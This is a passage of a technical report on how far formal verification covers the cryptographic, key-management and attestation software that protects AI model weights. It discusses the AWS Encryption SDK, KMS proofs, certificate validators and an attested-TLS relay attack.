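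None of the affected routines appears in AWS's table of verified algorithms. They may call verified hash functions or elliptic-curve arithmetic, but the faults were in the code that decides whether to accept a result. The timing leak would probably have gone undetected even if the table had included AES-CCM, because the SAW proofs of AES-GCM do not cover timing either. The PKCS7 flaws matter to an owner of weights if a service uses that format to check signed software or messages, and the revocation error matters if a key broker relies on split revocation lists to exclude a compromised machine.

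Another problem in AWS-LC involves its proofs more directly. The library includes mlkem-native, whose C code for ML-KEM has 191 proofs of memory and type safety, according to Amazon Web Services. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, reports that the project's verification approach failed to catch certain integer overflows, even though the project's definition of type safety includes the absence of overflow.

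### Proving the wrapper

If flaws gather in wrappers, developers can try to verify the wrappers too. *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* (Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for part of Sandwich, a SandboxAQ library that gives programs one simple interface to OpenSSL, BoringSSL and other libraries. The team worked with Cryspen and used hax.

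OpenSSL is easy to misuse. It can report that a TLS connection succeeded even though the server's certificate failed a check, because it can record that failure in a separate flag that the program must also read. Sandwich handles such details for the programmer, who writes a configuration listing the TLS versions, ciphers, certificates and server names to accept.

The team proved that these choices reach OpenSSL unchanged. For the minimum TLS version, they gave the OpenSSL function a precondition that its argument must equal the version in the user's configuration, and used F\* to prove that every call satisfies it. For certificate checking, they proved a postcondition that if Sandwich reports a successful connection, it has called the OpenSSL function that sets the checking mode, with the mode the user chose. They also proved that the code cannot stop unexpectedly, a property that the AES-GCM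 wrapper in libcrux-psq lacked.

The verified part is about 1,500 lines of Rust, and F\* completes the proofs in seconds once the developers have annotated the relevant functions. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that Sandwich validates certificates correctly, but their theorems show only that it gives OpenSSL the right instructions. The proofs assume that hax and OpenSSL's own certificate code are correct, and they apply only to the version of Sandwich that uses OpenSSL 3.

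A much larger project connects an application's security goals directly to its machine code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties such as authentication and forward secrecy for Signal's unmodified library on Arm processors. Forward secrecy means that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages. Lean checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, where a mistake like libcrux's x × x could do the same damage.

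## Can envelope encryption and key unwrapping be verified?

Even with a verified cipher, envelope encryption depends on a program that finds the right wrapped key, gets it unwrapped and puts the decrypted pieces back in order. AWS has written much of this program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but the Dafny code relies on unverified ciphers and network software. Researchers have also proved the security of the protocol that protects the top-level keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), but their proof does not cover the Java code and firmware that run the service.

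### What AWS wrote in Dafny

The AWS Encryption SDK encrypts data on the owner's machine and stores the wrapped data keys beside the ciphertext. Its companion, the Material Providers Library, uses components called keyrings to create, wrap and unwrap the data keys. AWS wrote that library in Dafny and compiles it to Java, .NET, Python, Rust and Go.

Dafny methods can have preconditions and postconditions, and an automated solver checks that the code meets them. Dafny also requires a proof that every array access stays in bounds, even if the programmer states no conditions. But Dafny has no runtime of its own. According to AWS's readme for the SDK's Dafny code, developers must translate the code into another language before using it, and that language must supply the cryptographic functions.

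How much of the SDK uses Dafny varies by language. AWS builds the .NET version with Dafny. It describes the Python version as a "native Python implementation", but users have been able to add the Dafny-built companion library since October 2024. The package index MvnRepository lists the companion library as a dependency of the Java version, along with a KMS client and the general cryptographic library Bouncy Castle. MvnRepository also flags two known vulnerabilities in the listed version of Bouncy Castle.

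AWS also keeps a specification of the SDK in English, with requirements marked by words such as "MUST". A tool called Duvet matches these requirements to comments in the code and reports any requirement that lacks an implementation or a test. Duvet does not analyse what the code does. If a programmer copied the sentence "the key identifiers MUST match" above a line that compared the wrong identifiers, Duvet would count the requirement as covered. Only a Dafny postcondition that expresses the same requirement would expose the mistake.

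### One decryption, step by step

Suppose a confidential virtual machine loads weights that the owner encrypted with the SDK, using a top-level key in AWS KMS. It first parses the file's header, which contains the algorithm, a random message ID, the frame size and one or more wrapped data keys. The header also contains an encryption context, a set of public labels such as the model's name and version. An attacker who controls the storage can change any byte of the header.

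A keyring then chooses a wrapped key from the entries marked "aws-kms" that have a well-formed key identifier. AWS recommends listing the exact keys that the program may use. A "discovery" keyring instead tries whatever key the header names, optionally within a list of approved accounts. Without the account list, an attacker who replaced the file might get the loader to accept a key from the attacker's own account.

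The keyring sends the wrapped key, the key identifier and the encryption context to the KMS. The KMS binds the context to the wrapped key, so unwrapping fails if somebody has altered the context. The keyring then checks that the reply names the expected top-level key and that the data key has the right length. If either check fails, the keyring tries the next wrapped key.

In its current default mode, the SDK uses the key-derivation function HKDF to compute an encryption key and a commitment value from the data key and the message ID. The commitment value must equal the one in the header. The SDK then checks the header's authentication tag and decrypts the file one frame at a time until it reaches a frame marked as final.

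The readme gives a command that runs the verifier on every Dafny file, but it doesn't list the theorems. The middle column below therefore shows what suitable conditions would establish at each step. An auditor would have to look for those conditions in the source.

| Step | What a Dafny proof can establish | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the header | Reads stay in bounds; reading a header recovers what the writer put in | Conversion between Dafny's data types and the target language's |
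| Select a wrapped key | Only permitted keys reach the KMS | The owner's list of permitted keys |
| Call the KMS | The request has the right fields; a reply naming the wrong key fails | Network client, TLS, login credentials and the KMS itself |
| Derive keys | HKDF receives the right inputs | HKDF and its hash function |
| Check the commitment | No plaintext comes out unless the values match | The hash function's resistance to collisions |
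| Decrypt frames | Frames are in order and the last one is present | AES-GCM |

Every row also depends on the Dafny compiler and on the target language's compiler or runtime. A verified cipher might not fill the gap in the last row, because the SDK authenticates additional data with each frame and AWS-LC's proof of AES-GCM does not cover such data.

According to the companion library's changelog, AWS has fixed several bugs at this boundary: external Python functions that should have returned times as integers, a Python cache that kept its lock after an unexpected error, and a missing operation on a Go data structure. These bugs look more likely to stop a program than to leak a key, but Dafny's proofs had to assume that such code behaved correctly.

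Before version 4.0.1, the handwritten Python SDK truncated key provider names containing non-ASCII characters when it wrote them to the header, so the reader needed a workaround to decrypt the file. Dafny is good at preventing this type of bug. A proof that reading a header recovers exactly what the writer put in would have failed on this code.

### Splitting two terabytes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 TB. AES-GCM cannot encrypt that much under one nonce. It generates its stream of bytes by encrypting the nonce together with a 32-bit block counter, which leaves 2^32 − 2 values for the data. Each block holds 16 bytes, so the limit is

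    (2^32 − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

or just under 64 GiB. Beyond that, the counter would repeat, and so would the stream. Dividing 2 × 10^12 by the limit gives 29.1, so the owner needs at least 30 separately encrypted pieces: 29 full ones and a last piece of about 7 GB.

Each piece has its own tag, which shows only that this piece is intact. An attacker with write access to the storage could swap pieces 7 and 8, repeat one, or replace one with a piece from an older model encrypted under the same key, and all the tags would still be valid. Deleting the last piece would remove about 0.4 per cent of the weights, and a loader that read until the data ran out would not detect the loss. The code that counts pieces and recognises the end of a file is therefore as important to integrity as the cipher.

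Pieces of 64 GiB are also impractical because a program can check a tag only after processing the whole piece, so it would have to hold 64 GiB of unauthenticated plaintext or start using it before the check. The SDK's frames are much smaller, 4,096 bytes by default. Each ordinary frame consists of a 4-byte sequence number, a 12-byte nonce, the encrypted content and a 16-byte tag. The tag also covers the message ID, the sequence number, the content's length and a label that distinguishes ordinary frames from the final one.

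This format stops all the attacks above. A frame moved from position 7 to position 8 has the wrong number, and changing the number invalidates the tag. A frame from another file has the wrong message ID. If an attacker cuts the file short, the final frame is missing, and they cannot relabel an ordinary frame as final without the key.

At the default frame size, a 2 TB file becomes 488,281,250 frames, whose sequence numbers, nonces and tags add about 15.6 GB. AWS advises larger frames for large files. Frames of 1 MiB would reduce the count to about 1.9 million and the overhead to about 61 MB. With 256-byte frames, the file would need 7.8 billion frames, more than a 32-bit sequence number can represent. The SDK must refuse such a file because it bases each nonce on the sequence number. If the number wrapped around, nonces would repeat, as they did in hpke-rs.

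In Dafny, a programmer can express correct ordering as a loop invariant that, after k frames, the output is the plaintext of frames 1 to k in order. A postcondition can add that the function reports success only after the final frame. But a streaming interface releases plaintext before the end of the file, so a model server should not begin serving until decryption has finished.

If an attacker replaces the whole file with an older version, checking frame numbers won't detect it. The owner can put the model's version in the encryption context, but the loader has to compare it with the version it expects. Since version 4.0.0, the Python SDK has supported a stricter option, when used with the companion library, that leaves chosen labels out of the file and requires the loader to supply them. If the loader supplies version 7 but the file contains version 6 of the model, decryption fails.

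An owner who wants to decrypt on many cores can store the model as several SDK messages. The owner must then also protect the order of the messages, for example by including a piece number in each message's encryption context. AWS warns Python users not to share a keyring between threads if it calls the KMS. Dafny verifies code as a single sequence of steps, so its proofs do not show what happens if a parallel loader shares such a keyring anyway.

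### Key commitment

An encryption scheme is key-committing if each ciphertext can be decrypted successfully under only one key. AES-GCM is not key-committing. Someone who knows two keys can construct a ciphertext and tag that are valid under both keys but decrypt to a different plaintext under each. Cryptographers call this attack "Invisible Salamanders".

The attack can undermine a check on which model is running, though it does not reveal the model's weights. A safety team and a production server could load the same encrypted file, confirm its checksum, and still decrypt different models because they had unwrapped different data keys. The SDK's commitment value prevents this because the attacker would need to find two keys that produce the same value, which amounts to finding a collision in the hash function.

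AWS has separate libraries for encrypting files before they are uploaded to Amazon S3, its file storage service. These libraries lacked key commitment until late 2025. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) covers the Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby versions. The problem arose when an owner kept the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file" instead of the stored object's metadata. A user with write access to the storage could then introduce a different wrapped key that decrypted the file to something else, according to *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

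AWS fixed the clients in two stages. A minor release can read files with commitments but not write them, and a new major release can do both. An owner can therefore update every machine that loads weights before any machine starts writing the new format. The upgrade does not add commitments to existing files, so the owner would have to encrypt those files again to gain them.

These six clients appear to be ordinary handwritten code. The Dafny companion library does not support C++, PHP or Ruby, and AWS's bulletin does not mention Dafny in connection with the other three. Verifying the clients in Dafny might not have helped, because the file format they followed lacked key commitment. A proof that the code implemented the format correctly could still have succeeded unless the specification required key commitment.

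A later flaw was a mistake in the code. AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) reports that the Python Encryption SDK could skip key commitment even when its user had required it. The faulty component was a cache that saves keys and settings for reuse, to avoid a call to the KMS for every encryption. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2387* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists four conditions:

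- Two SDK clients in one process share a cache but have different commitment policies.
- The client with the weaker policy encrypts first.
- Both clients use matching encryption contexts.
- Both use the default algorithm.

The cache then stores settings without commitment and returns them to the stricter client, which encrypts without checking them. This could happen while an owner was migrating from version 1 of the SDK, which did not support commitment. The flaw affects encryption, so it puts the program that prepares the weights at risk. A loader with the SDK's default policy should reject the resulting file, because that policy also requires commitment for decryption.

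The cache belongs to the native Python SDK, and the faulty code was not written in Dafny. The flaw was present in versions 2 and 3, before AWS added support for the Dafny library. AWS fixed it in versions 3.3.1 and 4.0.5 by checking the cached settings against the client's policy. If the encryption function had been verified against the postcondition "if the policy requires commitment and encryption succeeds, the message contains a commitment", the verifier would have rejected it until somebody added that check, because the postcondition must hold whatever the cache returns.

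### The proof behind AWS KMS

When the SDK sends the KMS a data key to unwrap, the KMS decrypts it with the customer's top-level key. AWS stores that top-level key encrypted under a domain key, which exists in plaintext only in the memory of hardware security modules (HSMs). A domain is a group of HSMs, servers and human operators that share domain keys. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves the security of the protocol that manages domains, using EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography.

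Their model includes a malicious insider who can add and remove servers and HSMs and can insert, change or delete messages between them. The insider's best attack would be to get a fake HSM into a domain, because the genuine HSMs would then encrypt the domain keys for it. To prevent this, an HSM accepts a new member only if at least n operators from the existing group have signed for it.

The proof assumes that any n operators include at least one honest person, who signs only for genuine members. If n is 2, it takes two dishonest operators to break the system. The proof then works by induction. If the group is genuine before a change, it is genuine afterwards too, because at least one honest operator has vouched for each new member. HSMs can therefore check a change without storing the domain's history. The proof also assumes unforgeable signatures and a hash function without collisions,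 because each version of the group identifies its predecessor by a hash.

The theorem compares the protocol with an imaginary service that cannot leak. The imaginary service encrypts a string of zeros in place of each message and keeps the real message in a private table, so its ciphertexts reveal only the message's length. The attacker's chance of breaking the real protocol, and so of telling the two apart, is smaller than

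    2 × ((q_ops + q_hsm) × ε_sig + q_dom × ε_enc + ε_hash + ε_pub + ε_coll)

Here q_ops, q_hsm and q_dom are upper limits on the numbers of operators, HSMs and domain keys. The first four ε terms are the chances of breaking the signatures, the authenticated encryption, the hash function and the public-key encryption. The last is the chance of an accidental collision between signature keys. With 100 operators, 1,000 HSMs, 1,000 domain keys and each ε equal to 2^−100, the total would be about 2^−88, which is negligible. The insider could still make the service stop responding.

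The EasyCrypt files run to about 15,000 lines, of which 500 specify the protocol. They do not cover how the KMS uses customers' keys once it has decrypted them, or how it decides whether a customer may use a key. Almeida and colleagues also postponed work on the channel that carries customers' requests from the servers to the HSMs. The KMS uses these unproved parts each time it unwraps a data key for model weights.

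The theorem also covers only the protocol, not the program that implements it, which in 2019 was about 16,500 lines of Java, excluding cryptographic libraries. AWS tested whether the program followed the protocol. It also ran an automated check, which needed only 323 annotations, after every code change. The check showed that no function returned a domain key without first encrypting it under another key. This guarantee is valuable but much weaker than the theorem. For example, if the Java code counted one operator's signature twice, a single dishonest operator could admit a fake HSM. The program would then encrypt the domain keys for that HSM, and the check would still pass.

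The public evidence for the HSMs comes from certification. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) describes firmware version 1.8.104, which meets Level 3 of a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The certification included tests of AES-GCM, key wrapping, signatures and other algorithms, but these tests do not prove that the firmware is correct. The policy marks "non-invasive security", which covers attacks such as measuring power consumption, as not applicable.

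According to the policy, AWS can also configure most commands to require one or more authorised people or machines. The theorem's central assumption therefore depends partly on this setting. If one operator could approve a new HSM, the assumption would hold only if every operator were honest.

### A verified engine for permission checks

A key service must also refuse callers who have no right to a key. AWS's services share an authorisation engine that checks each request against the customer's policies. It handles a billion calls a second and protects more than 200 services, presumably including KMS. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS spent four years replacing the engine with a verified version, which went into service in 2024.

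They wrote a new engine in Dafny instead of verifying the existing Java code, because the available tools did not handle that code's exceptions and changing data structures well. The core of the specification is short: the engine accepts a request if at least one applicable rule allows it and none denies it, and refuses it otherwise. They proved that the code follows the full specification. They also proved 52 facts about the specification itself, including that a denial always overrides a permission. An owner could rely on this fact when writing a rule that bars everyone except the inference servers from decrypting a model's key.

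The new engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe Java's standard libraries, and Dafny accepts these descriptions without proof. Dafny's own compiler produced Java that was too slow and too hard to read, so the team wrote another. They did not verify the new compiler, but they tested it on randomly generated programs, which exposed several bugs, and made its output readable enough for Java experts to review. The finished engine was three times as fast as the old one.

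The specification needed the most correction. Early tests against the old engine revealed 13 differences. The team then ran both engines side by side on real requests throughout 2023, increasing the share of samples from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent. They found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 samples, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion calls a second.

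This is strong evidence that permission checks can be verified at the scale a key service needs. But few owners could repeat the comparison, because it required an older engine and a very large number of real requests. Agreement also shows only that the new engine behaves like the old one. If both made the same mistake on a rare kind of policy, the comparison would not reveal it, although one of the 52 proofs might.

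A correct engine enforces whatever policy it is given, so it would not stop an attacker who had taken over the owner's administrator account and changed the policy. If the policy requires an attestation report, the engine can compare the report's measurement with the value in the policy, but it depends on other code to establish that the measurement came from genuine hardware.

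## Can verified code check attestation reports and certificate chains?

Before a permission engine can rely on a measurement, other code must parse a signed report, validate the certificates behind the signature, and check that the report belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection. Verified tools exist for certificates and some binary formats, but researchers do not seem to have combined them into a checker for the reports that Intel, AMD, AWS and NVIDIA hardware produces. A serious flaw disclosed in 2026 concerned the link between the report and the connection, which a verified parser does not protect.

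### What a key service checks on an H100

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs prove their identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process for the H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and in nvTrust, its open-source attestation software. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret stored in the fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs its reports with it.

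Before a key service unwraps a data key, it or a verifier that it trusts has to complete five checks:

1. Validate the certificate chain. An H100 has five certificates. The attestation certificate vouches for the key that signs reports, the device identity certificate vouches for the chip, and the provisioner, model and root certificates connect the chip to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one.

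2. Check for revocation. The verifier asks an NVIDIA server about the certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

3. Parse the report and check its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

4. Compare the measurements with approved values. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for those versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier must also validate. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values and rejects the GPU if any of them differs.

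5. Tie the report to the current session, so that an attacker cannot present an old report or one from another machine.

The fourth check can pass a GPU with old, vulnerable firmware, because the verifier chooses the manifests by the version numbers in the report and so compares the old firmware with its own manifest. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest's certificate, the owner needs a separate rule that sets a minimum version. The owner must also decide whether to release the key when the OCSP server does not answer. Refusing could stop every inference server during an outage, while releasing the key would let an attacker who controls the network bypass the revocation check.

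In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine. A remote key service that accepts the verifier's result therefore relies on the CPU's attestation report to show that the verifier is running the approved code, so the GPU check can be no more reliable than the CPU check.

### What a verified parser guarantees

A parser turns bytes into structured values, and a serializer turns values into bytes. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* describes a tool that generates both from a description of the format. It defines correctness with two equations:

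    parse(serialize(m)) = m
    serialize(parse(b)) = b    for every valid message b

The first equation means that a reader recovers what the writer encoded. A Rust library with more than 80 million downloads broke this rule by encoding the identifiers 1.2.128 and 1.2.0 as the same bytes, so a reader could not tell them apart. Certificates use such identifiers to name things like signature algorithms.

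The second equation means that each value has only one valid encoding, a property called non-malleability. CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, lacks this property in general. For example, the number 5 can be encoded in one byte (05), two bytes (18 05) or three (19 00 05). Suppose a service stores the hash of every message it has accepted so it can refuse repeats. An attacker could re-encode a number in an unsigned part of an old message, which changes the hash but not the meaning, and the service would accept the message again.

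EverParse's parsers also come with proofs of memory safety. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) extends the tool to CBOR, which is harder to parse safely because its arrays can contain other arrays to any depth. A parser that calls itself at each level could run out of stack space on a maliciously nested message. The paper's parser keeps only a count of the items left to read, so it needs the same amount of memory however deep the nesting goes. For the array [1, [2, 3]], the count starts at 1. The outer array's header uses up one item and adds two, so the count is 2. Reading the number 1 reduces it to 1, the inner header raises it to 2 again, and reading 2 and 3 brings it to 0.

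The team then formalised CDDL, a language for stating which CBOR messages a protocol allows. Their tool EverCDDL rejects ambiguous descriptions and generates C or Rust code for the rest. They used it on COSE, a standard for signing and encrypting CBOR data, and found two places where the standard's CDDL description differed from its English text. In one, the CDDL left out a rule that two header fields must never appear together. They also verified a function that checks COSE signatures, proving that any content it returns has a valid signature under the given public key.

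The code is fast enough for attestation. It took 3.33 microseconds to validate and parse a record with eight numbers, compared with 1.91 for QCBOR and 3.78 for TinyCBOR, two ordinary libraries. Parsing 100 MB of nested arrays after validation took it 4.92 seconds, while the other two took less than 3, but attestation documents are only a few kilobytes long. Verifying a COSE signature with HACL\* took 58.2 microseconds, of which parsing took about 2.4.

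The proofs for the new parsers assume that nothing else can change the bytes during parsing. A malicious host can change memory that it shares with a confidential virtual machine, so the program must copy a message into private memory before parsing it. EverParse's older C parsers address the risk of changing bytes with a proof that they never read the same byte twice. Microsoft uses such parsers in Windows and Azure to check network packets that pass through its Hyper-V hypervisor.

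Researchers have also verified code that produces attestation evidence. DICE is an industry standard for measured boot, in which each stage of start-up measures the next and derives keys from the result, much as the H100 does. In *DICE\**, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) verified an implementation that includes a library for creating certificates. They proved it functionally correct, memory-safe and resistant to timing and cache leaks, and ran it in a microcontroller's boot firmware with little or no effect on code size or boot time. EverCDDL now provides parsers for messages in a related standard, the DICE Protection Environment, which extends to cloud machines. None of this work covers NVIDIA's boot firmware, most of which is closed.

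### Two verified certificate validators

Most certificates used on the internet and in attestation follow the X.509 standard. A validator parses each certificate, searches for a chain linking the certificate being checked to a trusted root, and applies rules about dates, permitted uses and other fields. Mistakes in this logic let attackers impersonate servers, as in the TLS program Bertie, or use revoked certificates, as in AWS-LC.

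In *ARMOR*, Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues wrote a certificate-chain validator in Agda, a language for programs and proofs. They proved that the parser accepts exactly the certificates that fit their specification, that the chain builder finds every possible chain and no false ones, and that each of their checks on certificate fields succeeds only when the rule it checks holds. The proofs don't cover the Python program that connects these parts and verifies signatures, or the code that normalises names before comparing them.

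Debnath and colleagues compared ARMOR with 11 other libraries on two million real certificate chains. It gave the same answer as each library at least 99.48 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements had two causes. ARMOR rejected 5,053 chains containing a serial number of zero, which the standard forbids in one sentence and appears to allow in another. It also accepted 5,253 chains that Bouncy Castle and two other libraries rejected because those libraries failed to find a valid path. In five cases ARMOR was wrong because Debnath and colleagues had misread a rule about revocation lists when they wrote the specification.

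ARMOR needed about 2.6 seconds and a gigabyte of memory to validate each chain, compared with 0.03 seconds and 4 MB for BoringSSL. That is too much for a browser, but probably acceptable for a key service that releases one key each time an inference server starts. Its missing features are a bigger obstacle. ARMOR supports only RSA signatures, so it could not validate the H100's chain, which uses elliptic-curve signatures. It also does not check revocation.

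*Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (2025) describes a newer validator, Verdict, that removes the speed problem. Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues wrote it in Rust and verified it with the tool Verus. Its main theorem states that Verdict accepts a certificate if and only if there is a path from a trusted root to that certificate in which every issuer has signed the next certificate, no certificate appears twice, and a user-supplied policy accepts the path.

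Lin and colleagues wrote policies that imitate Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, and tested them on 10.6 million chains. The Chrome and Firefox policies matched the originals on every chain. The OpenSSL policy differed on seven, all because of a bug in OpenSSL that made it stop before trying another path. Checking a chain took 157 to 174 microseconds on average, slightly faster than Firefox but about half as fast as Chrome. Checking signatures took most of this time. With AWS-LC's faster, unverified routines for the most common signature types, the average fell below 90 microseconds for all three policies.

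Verdict supports the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384, so it comes much closer to what an H100 needs. For P-384 it uses AWS-LC, which has since removed its P-384 signature proof from its list of verified algorithms. Users must also trust about 670 lines of glue code around the cryptographic libraries. Verdict can check certificates against a fixed revocation list, but it does not support OCSP. A service could use separate code to query NVIDIA's server and pass the results to the policy, but that code would need its own parser and signature check. Verdict's documentation still describes it as "a very experimental tool".

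### Evidence without a verified parser

The published work on EverParse, ARMOR and Verdict includes no parser for the evidence of the four main suppliers. The gaps vary in size:

| Evidence | Format | Closest verified code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX quote | Binary structure with certificates attached | EverParse for the quote, Verdict for the certificates | A specification of the quote and of Intel's own certificate fields |
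| AMD SEV-SNP report | Binary structure with fields in fixed positions | EverParse | A specification of the report; support for the RSA-PSS signatures on AMD's certificates |
| AWS Nitro attestation document | CBOR inside a COSE envelope | EverCDDL | Support for the order of the document's fields; a verified P-384 signature check |
| NVIDIA GPU report | Records in the format of SPDM, a standard for authenticating devices, plus NVIDIA's own data block | EverParse for the report, Verdict for the certificates | A specification of both parts; OCSP |
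| NVIDIA reference manifest | Signed XML | None of these tools | An XML parser and signature check |

AMD's report would probably be the easiest to add, because a parser only has to read fields of known length at known positions. The Nitro document, which comes from Amazon's isolated virtual machines, is harder to add than it looks. EverCDDL accepts only deterministic CBOR, which puts the fields of a record in a fixed order, with shorter names first. Nitro documents place "module_id" before "digest", so EverCDDL's parser would reject genuine documents. Someone would have to extend EverCDDL or persuade Amazon to change the format.

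Intel and AMD store chip-specific information, such as identifiers and firmware versions, in their own certificate extensions, and a key service may need to compare these values with the report. ARMOR interprets 14 standard extensions and skips the contents of others, while Verdict covers nine. A service that validates the chain with verified code could therefore still need unverified code to read the Intel and AMD fields.

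### A correct report under a wrong rule

Software can parse an attestation report correctly and still accept a machine it should reject, because a separate policy check determines whether the report's contents are acceptable. AMD's reports, for example, give a version number for each part of the processor's firmware, packed into one 64-bit number with the microcode version in the highest bits. Suppose an owner requires at least version 210 of the microcode and version 20 of the SEV-SNP firmware, and a report shows versions 211 and 8. The check should compare each version separately and reject the machine because its SEV-SNP firmware is too old. If it compares the two 64-bit numbers instead, it accepts the machine, because the higher microcode version makes the report's number larger whatever the other versions are.

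Rules also go out of date. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which the BadRAM attack relies on. The attestation report has a field showing whether the check finished. A key service whose policy predates this field would ignore it and release keys to machines that had never run the check.

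Owners may also want to accept only processors under a trusted operator's physical control. Ordinary attestation cannot express this rule, because a report shows that a processor is genuine but not who physically controls it. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor would therefore accept one held by an attacker, who might extract its signing key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a data centre's operator sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier would compare this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in a prototype, and an operator could revoke a compromised machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. AMD already offers a similar scheme for registered cloud providers, and Intel has one for its own processors. Sakurai's scheme works across suppliers, but the prototype has no formal proofs and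 relies on OpenSSL for its certificates.

Verdict suggests how to keep such rules manageable. Each of its browser policies is about 400 lines long and separate from the parser and path builder. Verdict compiles the policy into code with a proof that the two are equivalent. The policy itself must still be trusted, so Lin and colleagues also tried to prove that the three policies satisfied 20 requirements from the published standards. Chrome's satisfied 8, Firefox's 10 and OpenSSL's 11. Most of the failures were not security problems. For instance, Chrome does not check whether a trusted root certificate has expired.

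An owner could use the same method to prove facts about attestation, such as "no accepted report has debugging switched on" or "every accepted machine meets each minimum firmware version". The second proof would fail on the rule that compares 64-bit numbers. The key brokers in NVIDIA's two architectures are Trustee and Fortanix's products. Both let owners set policies, but NVIDIA's documents do not mention proofs of this kind for either.

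### A genuine report on the wrong connection

Suppose a key service opens a TLS connection to what it believes is a confidential virtual machine and asks for a report containing a fresh random number. The random number shows that the report is new, but an attacker can still pass off someone else's report:

1. The key service connects to the attacker's machine and sends its random number.
2. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine virtual machine that runs approved code.
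3. The genuine machine's hardware signs a report containing the number.
4. The attacker returns this report to the key service, which finds that the signature, certificates, measurements and random number are all correct.
5. The key service sends the data key over the connection, which ends at the attacker's machine.

This is a relay attack. "Attested TLS" is a family of protocols that try to prevent it by linking the report to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed several of them with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. They tested whether a report always belongs to one session:

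If the client accepts report E in a session with secret x,
    and the server issued E in a session with secret y, then x = y.

In the relay attack, x is the secret the key service shares with the attacker and y is the secret the attacker shares with the genuine machine, so the property fails.

Sardar and colleagues found four implementations vulnerable. One, a Meta AI system, linked its reports only to the client's random TLS number, which leaves it open to the attack described above. The other three also included the server's public key: Contrast, from the company Edgeless Systems; Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI; and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. An attacker who relays such a report cannot complete the connection without the matching private key, but may be able to get that key if the operator installs it from outside the virtual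 machine or if a bug leaks it.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates it 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex and requiring local access.

An attacker with full control of a confidential virtual machine could read both its private key and the weights. A smaller leak may expose only a few dozen bytes of memory, which is enough for a private key but a negligible part of a terabyte of weights. The attacker could then use the key to obtain the data key and decrypt a stolen copy of the whole file. The leak may also happen before any weights have reached the machine.

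Sardar and colleagues trace the problem to when the protocol sends the report. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server first agree on a shared secret and derive temporary keys from it. The server then sends its certificate, signs the messages exchanged so far and confirms that it has finished. The application key, which will encrypt the data key, depends on all these messages, so neither side can derive it earlier. The vulnerable protocols send the report with the server's certificate, before the client has authenticated the server and before the application key exists, so the report can be linked at best to the temporary handshake keys.

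Including more data from early in the handshake does not solve this. One proposal adds a value that both sides compute from the client's first message, but an attacker can forward that message unchanged and get the same value. Sardar and colleagues list three draft internet standards with this flaw. Requesting the report before the handshake is no better, since attackers can replay old reports or divert the client to another machine. Sardar and colleagues favour a fourth draft that requests the report after the handshake, when the hardware can sign a value that depends on the complete exchange. Long-lived connections also need this if the client wants to repeat the attestation later.

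Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design limits the damage differently, by having the key service encrypt the data key to the short-lived public key in the report. An attacker who relays a genuine report then receives a ciphertext that only the genuine machine can decrypt, even if the TLS connection is compromised. A leaked private key would still defeat this protection, so the virtual machine should generate the key itself, use it once and erase it.

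A protocol that passes ProVerif's analysis can still be implemented incorrectly. A program could put the wrong value in the report, or the key service could fail to compare that value with the one from its own connection. A verifier such as Dafny or Verus could rule out the second mistake by proving, as a postcondition, that the key service's function releases a key only if the value in the report equals the one computed from the current connection.

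## How much of the network path for weights is verified?

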